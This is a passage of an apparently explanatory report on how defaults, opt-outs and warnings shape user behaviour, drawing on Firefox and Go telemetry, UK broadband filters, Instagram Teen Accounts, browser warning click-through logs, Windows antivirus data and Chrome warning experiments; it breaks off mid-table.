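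The extremes are unlikely, but users who send no telemetry can easily differ from the rest in exactly what a maker wants to measure. A Mozilla engineer's blog, ritter.vg, describes a setting that makes it harder for websites to recognise a particular browser. Its users complained so often that managers considered blocking it, and the engineer used telemetry to show that they were a tiny minority. They probably were, but people who seek out such a setting are also more likely to turn telemetry off, so the count was presumably too low.

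The same blog has an example of what a maker loses without data. Mozilla once removed a risky programming function from the main part of Firefox. The change passed every automated test and weeks of use by its own people, then broke Nightly for the public. Telemetry showed that many enthusiasts were customising Firefox with scripts that relied on the function. The engineer could then contact them and work around the problem before trying again. If they had all opted out, Mozilla would have had to rely on their complaints.

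In 2018 Mozilla tried to measure directly what share of Firefox users had telemetry switched off. It automatically installed a small add-on in 1% of Firefox copies that reported the browser version, the operating system and whether telemetry was on, with no user identifier (Brinkmann, 2018, *Mozilla wants to estimate Firefox's Telemetry-off population*). According to Mozilla's technical documentation page *"coverage" ping*, the add-on sent this report even when telemetry was off, and users could opt out of it separately.

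The message had to ignore the telemetry setting because Mozilla wanted to count the people who had turned telemetry off. Critics objected that Mozilla was collecting data from people who had asked it not to. Any such message also exposes the sender's internet address. Brinkmann found the separate opt-out mentioned only on Mozilla's bug tracker. Mozilla appears never to have published the result. A reader of Brinkmann's article asked for it in April 2019, but nobody replied with a figure. The message is now off by default.

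When a user turns telemetry off, Firefox sends a final message asking Mozilla to delete the user's data. Mozilla's *Never Look at the Data* (2023) reports that the number of these requests is roughly constant over time, so there is no sign that opt-outs are becoming more frequent. But the total number of users with telemetry off can't be calculated from these requests alone, because it also depends on how many people turn it back on and how many copies of Firefox had it off from the start.

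Since version 136, Firefox has also sent a separate daily message to count active users. Mozilla's *Manage daily usage ping data collection settings in Firefox* explains how to turn it off. The count includes people who turn off telemetry but leave this message on, but it misses anyone who turns off both.

### Go's change from opt-out to opt-in

In February 2023, Russ Cox of the Go team proposed telemetry for Go that would be on by default. Cox (2023) defended this in *Go and telemetry* by arguing that the vast majority of users never change a default. The developer he was answering liked most of the design but called opt-out "a non-starter for me, sorry".

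Later that month Cox changed the plan to opt-in, and *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* gives his reasons. Several people had told him that this was the first telemetry system they would choose to join, but that they would turn it off if it came switched on, so an opt-out system would have lost them. Others worried that if outsiders knew that only one company used some rare configuration, they might be able to pick out its reports in the published records and learn other things about it. Cox couldn't see how an attacker would exploit this but didn't want to dismiss it. He also feared that other projects would cite Go to justify opt-out systems that collected far more.

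Opt-in has a cost for the people who join. The number of reports Go needs depends on the precision it wants and hardly at all on how many people use Go. To estimate a percentage to within a margin e with 99% confidence, a random sample needs about

n = 2.58² × 0.25 / e²

reports, where 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly, the hardest case. For a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01), n is about 16,600. Cox uses a figure of 16,000 a week. If a million systems take part, each has a 1.6% chance of reporting in a given week and so reports less than once a year. If 100,000 take part, the chance is 16%, or about one report every six weeks.

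Cox therefore calls opt-in "fundamentally more invasive" for any given installation. Each participating installation does send more reports under opt-in, but its user has agreed to send them. The privacy case for opt-in rests mainly on that agreement, which someone who never noticed an opt-out setting hasn't given, however rarely their computer reports.

The formula also assumes that taking part is unrelated to what the team is measuring. Cox expected opt-in to over-represent people who use Go's graphical installer, read its blog, answer its surveys or write code in Microsoft's VS Code editor, and to miss many who install Go from the command line with a package manager. He argued that the data would still be useful, because if 10,000 reporting systems are all working, a problem is very unlikely to affect even 5% of all systems.

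The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* reports that telemetry first appeared in October 2023 in gopls, a program that helps code editors work with Go. About 100 people turned on uploading, and the team received almost no data from Windows. A fault that affected only Windows could therefore have been common among Go users without appearing in the uploaded data.

The team then added a prompt to the Go extension for VS Code, asking users whether they wanted to take part. Once the prompt had reached 5% of the extension's users, participation grew to about 1,800 a week. At 99% confidence, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points for a random sample of 100 and about 3 for one of 1,800. But the participants weren't a random sample, and the prompt had made VS Code users noticeably overrepresented. The team planned to correct this by prompting users of other editors too.

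Asking people directly raised participation far more than release notes and online discussion had, without changing the default. Prompting the other 95% of VS Code users might raise it to as much as 36,000, well above the 16,000 target. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the 1,800 included users of the extension's test version. The team had prompted all of those users, and they are likely to be unusually willing to participate.

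Even this small sample was useful for finding bugs. The team had put checks in gopls for conditions it believed could never occur, and telemetry showed that many of them did. Many were real faults that users might find mildly annoying but wouldn't bother to report. A single report can prove that a fault exists, but estimating how many people it affects requires a representative sample.

Go still keeps telemetry data on the user's own computer unless the user agrees to upload it. DevClass' *Things Go better with telemetry* reports that Microsoft's own build of Go has opt-out telemetry from Go 1.25 onward. Comparing participation under the two defaults would be interesting, but it would not isolate the effect of the default, because developers have mainly chosen Microsoft's build to meet an encryption standard that applies in fields such as finance and government.

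### Home internet filters in the UK

In 2013 the four largest home internet providers in the UK agreed with the government to offer filters against pornography and other adult material. The filters work on the provider's network and cover every device that uses the home connection. Ofcom, the communications regulator, called the method an "unavoidable choice", because new customers could not activate their connection without choosing whether to use the filters. Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of 'Porn Filters'* reports that the filter was already ticked on the form, so customers who did not want it had to opt out.

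Most new customers did not choose the filter. The table gives Ofcom's figures for new customers in 2014, as reported by Silicon UK, and for all customers in June 2015, as reported in ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015).

| Provider | New customers with the filter, 2014 | All customers with the filter, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
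| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% |

A pre-ticked box had little influence on people who had to look at it. This fits the donation experiment, in which people whose default was to donate made almost the same choices as people with no default. However, most people in that experiment wanted to donate, while most broadband customers apparently didn't want a filter.

Many customers had no children at home and so had little to gain from the filters. Take-up among all customers therefore understates take-up among families with children. If 30% of TalkTalk's customers had children at home, for instance, and nobody else used the filter, then 14% take-up overall would mean that almost half of those families used it.

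Ofcom's survey of parents avoids this problem. ISPreview reports that 26% of parents of children aged 5 to 15 used their provider's filter in 2015, up from 21% a year earlier, and that 57% had heard of such filters. So nearly half of the parents who knew about the filters used them. Among parents who didn't use filtering, about half preferred to talk to their children or supervise them in other ways, and four in ten trusted their child to be sensible. These are mostly considered reasons, so a different default might not have changed many minds.

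The filters also wrongly blocked the websites of some charities and educational organisations. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, claimed that UK providers were blocking one site in five. Households without children had to put up with these errors while getting almost none of the protection.

Virgin Media's figure for 2014 was low because many customers were never offered the choice. Hopping, in *Just one in seven households use porn filters*, reports that only 35% were getting it. Most new installations involved a visit from an engineer, and Virgin believed that the engineers often activated the connection themselves and skipped the question. If the 4% refers to all new customers, about 11% of those offered the choice took the filter, which is more than at Sky or BT. When the engineer skipped the question, the filter apparently stayed off, so the default in practice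 was off even though the box on the form was ticked.

TalkTalk's figures of 36% and 14% cover different groups, so the fall probably doesn't mean that customers abandoned the filter. TalkTalk had offered a similar service since 2011, but existing customers at all the providers generally took up filters less often than new ones. ISPreview suggests that existing customers may have mistaken the offer for spam.

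Sky eventually switched the filter on for existing customers who ignored its notices, though they could turn it off at any time. ISPreview credits this policy for Sky's lead. Only 8% of Sky's new customers had taken the filter in 2014, when they had to answer, so most of the 30–40% who had it in 2015 had probably never answered. Some of them may have been glad to have the filter and others may not have known it was on, but the take-up figure includes both.

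A filter that is switched on can also fail to stop a determined child. A quarter of parents thought their child could get around the provider's filter, but only 6% of children aged 12 to 15 said they knew how to use a proxy site or VPN, which route traffic through another computer, and 1% said they had used one. ISPreview doubts that children always answer such questions honestly.

### Instagram's Teen Accounts

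The adult account holder decided whether to keep the UK filters, whereas a teenager and a parent share that decision on Instagram. Meta introduced Teen Accounts in 2024 and enrols all teenagers automatically. The accounts limit who can contact them and what they see. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* states that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 in the United States have stayed in these restrictions.

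But users under 16 can't loosen the settings without a parent's permission, so the 97% doesn't measure how many teenagers want them. Suppose that 30% want looser settings, a third of those ask a parent, and parents agree to 30% of the requests. Then only 3% loosen them, and retention is 97%. Retention would also be 97% if only 3% wanted looser settings and all of them asked and got permission. Meta would have to publish the number of requests and refusals to distinguish these cases.

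The 97% also leaves out teenagers who have an adult account because they gave a false birth date. Meta uses AI to look for them and move them into Teen Accounts, and acknowledges that some teenagers try to get around the protections.

Retention was slightly lower for a newer content setting, modelled on film ratings for ages 13 and up. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* reports that nine in ten teenagers have stayed in it since its launch in four countries in October 2025. Anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission to see looser content. Some of those who left may have moved to a stricter setting, which Meta introduced at the same time for parents who wanted more protection.

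Instagram's parental supervision is off by default, and by the end of 2022 fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned it on, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Social Media Today. Of the parents involved, only a single-digit percentage had changed any of their child's settings. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 1% of teenagers on Instagram had a parent who had used supervision to change a setting.

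Parents who rarely open the settings will leave supervision off and Teen Accounts unchanged, so inertia can explain much of both figures. The comparison is rough, since these are different features and only one has a permission rule. Still, the 97% does not show that nearly all parents had considered the restrictions and approved of them.

High retention helps little if the restrictions don't work, and whether they work is disputed. Meta faces lawsuits over harm to young users, including allegations that its leaders ignored warnings about harmful content and features. Meta denies the allegations and cites Teen Accounts as evidence of its efforts to protect them.

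Meta also commissioned a test from Alice, a company that tries to break online safety systems to find their weaknesses. Alice's researchers saw 68% less mature content on Teen Accounts than on a competitor's version for teenagers. They confirmed that a teenager could not choose the loosest content setting without a parent's permission. But they also found that teenagers could still interact with a few accounts that regularly shared unsuitable material, and that Meta's rules didn't cover videos of "car surfing", a dangerous stunt that had recently become popular. Meta says it fixed both problems.

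The test is good evidence that the lock on the setting works, but weaker evidence about the content teenagers see. It used Meta's own guidelines to define mature content, and 68% less of it than a competitor could still be a lot. In a separate survey by Meta, most parents judged fewer than 2% of the Facebook posts recommended to teenagers to be inappropriate. A teenager who scrolls through 200 posts a day could still see three or four inappropriate ones.

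In August 2026, Meta agreed to stricter limits for users under 18 in a settlement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia (Meta, 2026). The settlement still needs court approval. These users will have a daily limit of two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined, which only a parent's permission can lift. By default, both apps will also be unavailable to them from midnight to 6 a.m. Direct messages are exempt, which removes what might have been the strongest reason to get around the limits.

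Teenagers won't be able to remove some of the agreement's protections on their own, but others are optional. Unless a parent requires these, teenagers will have to turn off autoplay themselves and choose a feed that Meta's algorithms don't personalise.

An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance each year for five years and report to the states, so evidence about the protections will no longer come only from tests that Meta commissioned. Meta will also tell parents when their teenager tries to change the protective settings. A published count of those attempts would help show how many teenagers keep the restrictions only because they can't turn them off.

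Teenagers can still avoid Meta's limits by opening another app. Meta expects this and is pressing TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. About $5.3 billion of its $18 billion payment to the states depends on the two companies introducing similar measures and making their own payments. Until they do, a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit and moves to TikTok will count as retained in Meta's figures.

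## What usage logs show about browser warnings and antivirus

Meta's retention figures show how many teenagers stay in a setting. Logs from software on users' devices can also show what they do when a warning interrupts them and whether their protection is running. The largest published examples cover browser warnings in 2013 and antivirus programs on Windows between 2012 and 2017.

### How a browser decides to warn

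When Akhawe and Felt ran their study in 2013, Chrome and Firefox both relied on Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying phishing and malware sites. Each browser regularly downloaded a copy of Google's list. If a user tried to open a page on that copy, the browser checked with Google whether the page was still listed, and showed a warning only if it was. This second check helped keep false alarms rare by preventing warnings about pages Google had cleared since the last download.

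When an ordinary page loaded one item, such as an advertisement, from a listed address, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox blocked the item and showed the rest of the page without a warning. Firefox users therefore saw fewer warnings.

Certificate warnings come from a different check, in which the browser tests whether an authority it trusts has vouched for the site's certificate. The check fails if an attacker is impersonating the site, but also if the owner has let the certificate expire, set it up for the wrong address or signed it themselves. The browser usually can't tell an attack from such a mistake. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning.

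### How often users clicked through

The browsers logged 25.4 million warnings between late April and early July 2013. The table shows the share that users overrode.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users turned back from more than three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings in both browsers. Laboratory studies had led security experts to expect users to click through many more. Two of these studies had measured click-through rates of 55% to 80% for a certificate warning very similar to Firefox's. In one, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Logs avoid this problem because they record normal browsing.

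The 33.0% for Firefox is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from only 10,976 warnings, all in pre-release versions of the browser. Firefox originally also counted certificate warnings inside frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, where users might not notice a warning. That count gave a click-through rate of 4.3%. The corrected measurement had not yet reached the ordinary release, so Akhawe and Felt had to use the smaller pre-release sample.

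Chrome's clickthrough rate for malware warnings varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its average. Akhawe and Felt suspect that advertisements explain the difference. If a well-known site accidentally loads a malicious advertisement, Chrome warns users away from a site they trust, and many of them mistake the correct warning for a false alarm. Firefox doesn't show a warning in this case.

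### Technical users, extra clicks and frequent warnings

Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, and Windows users 8.9%. Linux doesn't protect anyone from typing a password into a fake site, though its users have some reason to ignore malware warnings, since little malware targets Linux. People on Chrome's daily test version overrode 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate in the ordinary release.

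The pattern has exceptions. Linux users overrode Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did (13.9% against 23.5%), and users of Firefox's daily test version overrode malware warnings at almost the same rate as users of its ordinary release. Akhawe and Felt assumed, without checking, that people who use Linux or test versions are more technical. If they are, they may trust their computers more, feel curious about blocked pages or find the warnings patronising. Some may open dangerous pages for work. Akhawe and Felt removed a few apparent malware researchers from the Chrome data but could not do the same for Firefox.

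Extra clicks seemed to deter few people. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware or phishing warning, first on a small "Advanced" link, while Firefox users had to click only once. Chrome's designers had expected the extra step to be a strong deterrent, yet Chrome's click-through rates were higher than Firefox's. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and about 85% of the people who reached the third click completed it.

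Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning and then take whatever steps are needed to carry it out. In the model of one user and one setting, a click or two makes switching barely any harder. The browsers differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison can't show that the extra click had no effect.

Users were quickest to dismiss the most frequent certificate error. Untrusted issuers caused 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users overrode 81.8% of these. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of the warnings, and users overrode 57.4% of these. Users clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds and about half of the expired-certificate warnings within 2.7 seconds.

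Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue, which psychologists call habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal they see repeatedly. The logs are also consistent with another explanation. A site whose owner signed the certificate triggered the same warning on every visit, because Chrome did not remember approvals. A regular visitor who clicked within two seconds may have considered the risk on the first visit and seen no reason to do so again. An expired certificate is more likely to surprise people, because the site worked normally the day before.

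Some users clearly thought about what they were doing. Firefox had a pre-ticked box for storing each approval permanently, and users unticked it 21.3% of the time. They presumably wanted to see the page but did not fully trust the site. But hardly anyone looked for more information. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" section on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details".

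### Why Chrome's certificate rate was twice Firefox's

Akhawe and Felt consider five explanations for the gap of 37 percentage points between the browsers' certificate warnings. They largely reject the number of clicks as an explanation, for the reasons above. Firefox's warning also looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, and its users may have been more cautious. Both probably contributed, but the gaps were only 16 and 9 points for the malware and phishing warnings, which also looked different in the two browsers and had the same two groups of users.

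A fourth explanation is that Chrome had stricter rules for certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. If the certificate check failed on one of these, the user couldn't continue. Warnings that users couldn't bypass made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and the study left them out of the click-through rates. If Chrome had let users continue past these warnings and all of them had turned back, its click-through rate would have been about 56% (70.2% × 0.8), narrowing the gap by about 14 points.

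The fifth is that Firefox saved exceptions and Chrome did not, so repeat visits raised only Chrome's override rate. This could account for the whole gap. Suppose users of both browsers turn back from 67 of every 100 faulty sites and approve the other 33. Firefox records an override rate of 33%. If Chrome users visit each approved site 4.8 times on average, Chrome records 158 overrides out of 225 warnings, which is 70%. With the stricter rules also taken into account, an average of 2.6 visits would be enough to explain the gap.

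That many repeat visits is plausible, since Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings showed an average of 3.7 in about five weeks. But Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people returned to the same site, so their logs can't show whether Chrome users were more reckless or just warned more often. Google had already begun experiments with different versions of the warning, which can separate these causes.

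The study also can't show how many people had turned the warnings off. Someone who switches off Safe Browsing sees no malware or phishing warnings and so isn't counted in the click-through rate. If the most annoyed users all switched it off, the rate would fall.

### Chrome's protection in 2025 and 2026

More recently, the marketing firm Stan Ventures reported that more than 1 billion users have opted in to Chrome's Enhanced protection. That number is striking because the setting is not the default, and Cox argues that the vast majority of users never change a default. The figure doesn't show how many people tried Enhanced protection and then left, or how users came to opt in. Accepting an on-screen offer takes much less effort than finding a setting, as Go's experience with its telemetry prompt suggests.

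SecurityWeek reports that Google planned to turn on HTTP warnings by default in April 2026 for Chrome users with Enhanced protection, six months before everyone else. Thompson and colleagues had announced a year in advance that the warnings would become the default. Enhanced protection users have asked for more protection, so starting with them makes complaints less likely. For the same reason, a low opt-out rate among them would be a poor predictor of the rate among Chrome's other users.

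Google also used the year to reduce the number of warnings. It contacted organisations responsible for many of the insecure connections and expected them to move to HTTPS before the new default arrived. Most visits to HTTP addresses were to sites that immediately redirect to HTTPS, so these sites already had a secure version. When a site stops using HTTP, its visitors no longer see the warning, and users are still warned about other insecure sites.

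### How many Windows computers had working antivirus

Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool runs every month on most Windows computers and removes certain common types of malware. If the computer's administrator has agreed to share data, the tool also reports to Microsoft whether an antivirus program is running and up to date, even when nothing has triggered a warning.

Alyias, Henry and colleagues (2013) found in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 14* that about 24% of the computers in this data had no up-to-date real-time protection in an average month in the second half of 2012. Each month the tool removed malware from 11.6 to 13.6 of every 1,000 unprotected computers, compared with 1.4 to 3.8 of every 1,000 protected ones. On average, unprotected computers were 5.5 times as likely to report an infection. In a later Microsoft post, *New infection rate data for unprotected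 computers*, the infection rate for computers that never had protection was 7.1 times the rate for those that always did.

Alyias and colleagues say that installing antivirus software can reduce infections by more than 80%. This figure appears to be the same 5.5 ratio restated as a percentage reduction, since 1 − 1/5.5 is 82%. It would be the effect of installing the software only if protected and unprotected computers were otherwise alike.

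The ratio also varied widely between countries. Unprotected computers were 14 times as likely to be infected as protected ones in Georgia but only 1.6 times as likely in South Korea, where two types of malware were getting past antivirus programs and infecting both groups. Because 5.5 is an average over many local conditions, a user who switches antivirus off could face a much larger or smaller increase in risk.

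### Protection that lapses

The 24% figure is not broken down by why computers were unprotected. Microsoft later published such a breakdown for Windows 8 and 8.1, covering July 2013 to June 2014. The table shows computers outside company networks, most of which were probably home computers.

| State of antivirus | Share of computers | Infected in an average month |
|---|---|---|
| On and up to date | 82.7% | 0.6% |
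| Subscription expired | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Off | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| On but out of date | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Paused | 0.4% | Not given |
| None found | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Expired subscriptions were the most common cause of missing protection, twice as common as antivirus that was off. An expired program still recognises old threats, but malware authors keep changing their code to avoid detection, so the program soon misses most current malware. Computers with expired software from one vendor had a monthly infection rate of 2.9%, higher than the rate for computers with no protection.

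On company networks, only 0.7% of computers had an expired antivirus subscription. Antivirus was off on 3.5% of them, slightly below the 4.7% for other computers. Almost all of the difference in protection between company and other computers therefore came from subscriptions. A company's IT department renews them, while a home user may forget or decline to pay.

Lapses also followed the timing of computer sales. The share of expired subscriptions was low in January 2013, soon after Windows 8 went on sale, and peaked at 10.1% in August as the free trials on new computers ran out. It began to rise again in March 2014, about three months after the holiday shopping season. Two vendors accounted for 87.9% of the expired trial versions. Protection could fall without millions of people changing their minds about antivirus, because a few companies had supplied it as trials that ended after three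 months unless the owner acted.

Early figures can overstate how many users keep antivirus protection. In late 2012, only 7% to 8% of Windows 8 computers were unprotected, but the system had been on sale for little more than two months and few antivirus trials had expired. In the later data, which include Windows 8.1, 9.1% of computers on company networks and 17.3% of other computers were unprotected.

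### What changed when Windows Defender took over

Windows 8 was the first version of Windows to include real-time antivirus by default. The program, Windows Defender, starts when the computer is first turned on, switches itself off if the owner installs another antivirus program, and starts again if no other antivirus is present. This protected people who removed their antivirus but not those whose subscription had expired, because the expired program was still running and Defender stayed off. Microsoft cites Blackbird and Pfeifer's *The global impact of anti-malware protection state on infection rates* for the finding that more than half of unprotected Windows 8 users had expired antivirus.

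Windows 8.1 changed what happened when an antivirus subscription lapsed. It first asked the user to renew or look for an alternative in the Windows Store. If the user did neither, a final prompt helped them restore protection. Users could still refuse, but Microsoft deliberately made staying protected easier. For people upgrading from Windows 8, the setup program also turned on Defender if their existing antivirus was incompatible with the new version. The share of expired subscriptions began to fall when Windows 8.1 came out in October 2013 and kept falling for several months. The timing suggests that the changes helped, although Microsoft didn't test them against a comparison group.

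By March 2017 the reasons for missing protection differed sharply between versions of Windows. Avena, Capriotti and colleagues (2017), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 22*, give the following main reasons:

| Version | Most common reason for missing protection |
|---|---|
| Windows Vista and 7 | No antivirus installed |
| Windows 8 and 8.1 | Antivirus installed but off |
| Windows 10 | Antivirus out of date, followed by temporarily paused |

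Vista and Windows 7 had no built-in antivirus that turned on when no other was installed, so an owner who did nothing could remain unprotected indefinitely. Defender made this rare on later versions.

A fall in expired subscriptions alone could produce the same ranking for Windows 8, even if users had not become more likely to turn their antivirus off. In the 2013–14 table, 17.3% of computers were unprotected, and 4.7% had antivirus that was turned off, which is 27% of the unprotected total. If expired subscriptions had fallen from 9.3% to 1% and nothing else had changed, 9% of computers would have been unprotected, and the same 4.7% would have made up 52% of that total.

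Hay (2017), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report (SIR) Volume 22 Highlights (Jan-Mar 2017)*, points out that many news sites made a related mistake with the 2017 report when they wrote that more than half of Windows 7 users had no antivirus. The chart they relied on covered only unprotected computers and broke them down by the reason they were unprotected. Hay admits to misreading it at first too.

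The 2017 data show that automatic replacement can nearly eliminate one kind of failure, a computer with no antivirus, while leaving others in place. A check of whether antivirus was on would miss outdated software, the most common failure on Windows 10. The data can't show how Defender performs today, since Microsoft has had almost ten years to change Windows.

### How many people switched antivirus off deliberately

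The 24% includes people who never installed an antivirus program, let one expire, missed its updates or switched it off. It also includes computers on which malware had disabled the antivirus without the owner's knowledge, so it doesn't measure how many people turned off their antivirus on purpose.

On Windows 8 and 8.1, at most 4.7% of computers outside company networks had antivirus that someone had deliberately switched off. That figure excludes owners who knowingly let a subscription expire, though they also made a choice. Alyias and colleagues list three motives for disabling or removing antivirus: it seems to slow the computer down, it seems unnecessary, or it blocks a program the user wants to run.

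Some computers are also unprotected only briefly. Microsoft requires antivirus on the roughly half a million computers it manages for its own staff, and in the first half of 2016 between 97.8% and 98.8% of them were running it each month. Microsoft says that most of the others were being rebuilt or otherwise changed, and that nobody had intentionally disabled their protection. A monthly check will therefore find a small percentage of computers unprotected even where antivirus is required.

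Antivirus that is off often comes back on. Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems*, followed more than 90 million computers with antivirus installed from June to September 2014. Between 5.4% and 5.7% had it off in any month. Of these, 20% to 26% had a different status a month later, and about three-quarters of those changes were back to working protection. Each month, 3.2% to 3.6% of protected computers lost that status, mostly because their antivirus went out of date or was off. The protected share stayed close to 88% throughout, although 40% of the computers changed status at least once. That share is not a retention rate, because the protected computers in September were not all the same ones as in June.

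Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues found expired antivirus on about 2% of computers, compared with Microsoft's 9.3% for an overlapping period. Their sample included company computers and older versions of Windows. Avena and colleagues note that Vista and Windows 7 do not report expired subscriptions, so the 2% figure almost certainly leaves out many expired subscriptions.

### Cause and effect

The infection figures are hard to interpret because some malware disables antivirus, so an infection can cause the missing protection. In 2013–14, antivirus was off on 4.7% of computers. The tool removed malware from 2.2% of these in an average month, almost four times the 0.6% rate for protected computers. Malware that disables antivirus would explain the whole difference if it had done so on just one in every 60 of the unprotected computers and the rest had the same infection rate as protected ones.

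Expired subscriptions provide better evidence, because malware doesn't cause a subscription to run out. Computers with expired antivirus had the same infection rate of 2.2%, which suggests that losing protection increases the risk. Their owners also didn't have to do anything to lose protection, whereas some people switch antivirus off to do something dangerous. Alyias and colleagues give the example of key generators, programs that let people use pirated software and that antivirus usually blocks. Someone who disables protection to run one is exposed to a riskier download as well as having a less protected computer.

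This comparison is observational, so lapsed antivirus may not account for the whole fourfold difference. People who ignore renewal notices may also ignore other updates, which could raise their infection rate even if their antivirus worked. The effect of a lapse is probably still substantial.

Infections might also drive people to change antivirus programs. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues report that users changed vendors on 34% of computers within four months, but on only 8% of those with no detected infection. They suggest that dissatisfied users switched after their antivirus missed something. However, these figures are hard to reconcile with the average infection rate they give for computers with antivirus, which is about 2%. For the overall figure to reach 34%, at least 28% of the computers would have had to be infected, even if every infected computer's user changed vendors. The figures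 may refer to different groups of computers, so they are weak evidence about why people switch.

The same study offers some evidence that antivirus protects other people. In countries where more computers had working protection, unprotected computers were also infected less often (a correlation of −0.85). Protected computers may have helped by spreading less malware, which is the externality in the economic models, or people in those countries may have been more careful online. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues consider both explanations but can't choose between them.

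### Who agreed to send data

The browser and antivirus logs cover only computers whose users or administrators agreed to share data. About 1% of Firefox users had opted in to telemetry at the time of the browser study. If people who opted in click through warnings more readily than others, as Akhawe and Felt suspected, the true click-through rates were lower than the measured ones.

The 2012 estimate that 24% of computers were unprotected could well be too low rather than too high. The removal tool reaches most computers through Windows Update, so it misses many that don't receive updates, and those are probably less likely to have working antivirus.

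Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues tried to limit this bias by randomly selecting one in ten of the computers that sent data. Random selection makes the sample representative of computers that report to Microsoft, but it can't correct for the ones that never do.

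## Controlled experiments on security warnings

Akhawe and Felt found that users overrode 70% of certificate warnings in Chrome and 33% in Firefox, but they could not tell from their logs how much of the difference came from the warnings and how much from the users. People choose their own browser, and those who choose Firefox may be more careful. Randomly assigning each user a version of the warning solves this problem. Every group then has about the same mix of cautious and careless people, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the warning.

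### Firefox's warning in Chrome

*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) describes a controlled experiment on Chrome users that ran for ten days in August 2013. SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS. The experiment compared Chrome's usual certificate warning with six alternatives, including a copy of Firefox's, and recorded 130,754 warnings.

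| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| The same, with a picture of a policeman | 68.9% |
| The same, with a picture of a criminal | 66.5% |
| The same, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| The copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| The copy in Google's colours and button style | 55.8% |

Showing Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning lowered their click-through rate by 12 percentage points, about a third of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The copy left out Firefox's final pop-up, which asked users whether to store their decision, because Chrome had no such option. About 15% of the Firefox users who reached that pop-up turned back. If Chrome users did the same, their click-through rate would fall by another 8 points (15% of 56.1%), and design would explain slightly more than half of the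 gap.

The pictures had little effect on whether users clicked through the warning. The researchers had expected a staring face to make users more careful, because earlier research had suggested that people behave more responsibly when they feel watched. The policeman had no such effect, and the criminal lowered the click-through rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Restyling the copy of Firefox's warning to look like a Google product also made no difference. Felt and colleagues therefore suspected that the wording, the layout or the clearer default button explained the copy's lower click-through rate.

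The researchers also ruled out the extra click as an explanation for why users obeyed the Firefox copy, but their evidence was incomplete. To get past the warning, users first had to click "I Understand the Risks", which revealed the real button. Of those who made the first click, 98% made the second. This figure leaves out anyone who never made the first click because they saw no way to proceed, and who would appear in the logs as having obeyed the warning. The experiment didn't include a version with the real button visible from the start, which would have settled the matter.

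### Obeying without understanding

Google then designed a new warning, described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues. They wanted users to understand the danger and make an informed decision or, failing that, at least to turn back. Their "adherence rate" is the share of warnings that users obey, or 100% minus the click-through rate.

The old text explained that the operating system did not trust the issuer of the site's certificate. The new text was headed "Your connection is not private" and warned in one sentence that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card numbers. On a standard readability formula, the old text scored at an eleventh-grade reading level and the new text scored between the sixth and seventh grades.

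To test understanding, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys that showed either the new text or the text of one of four existing browser warnings. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. The choices were that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, or that the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the old text apparently led people towards the wrong answer, and the new text only removed that effect.

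People also overestimated what an attacker could see. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored a warning on a bank's website, 65% of those who read the new text chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Only 18% chose the correct answer, bank statements.

The one encouraging survey result was that respondents, whichever text they read, thought a hacker was more likely to see their bank balance than the films they watched. Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that people can judge when a warning is likely to be false, since banks rarely misconfigure their sites. It could equally mean that people expect hackers to be more interested in money than in films.

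The new warning also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced", which revealed a line of grey text for proceeding. The old design had shown both choices equally prominently. The researchers call the new approach "opinionated design". For a month in mid-2014, they randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to one of four combinations.

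| Text | Design | Adherence rate | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
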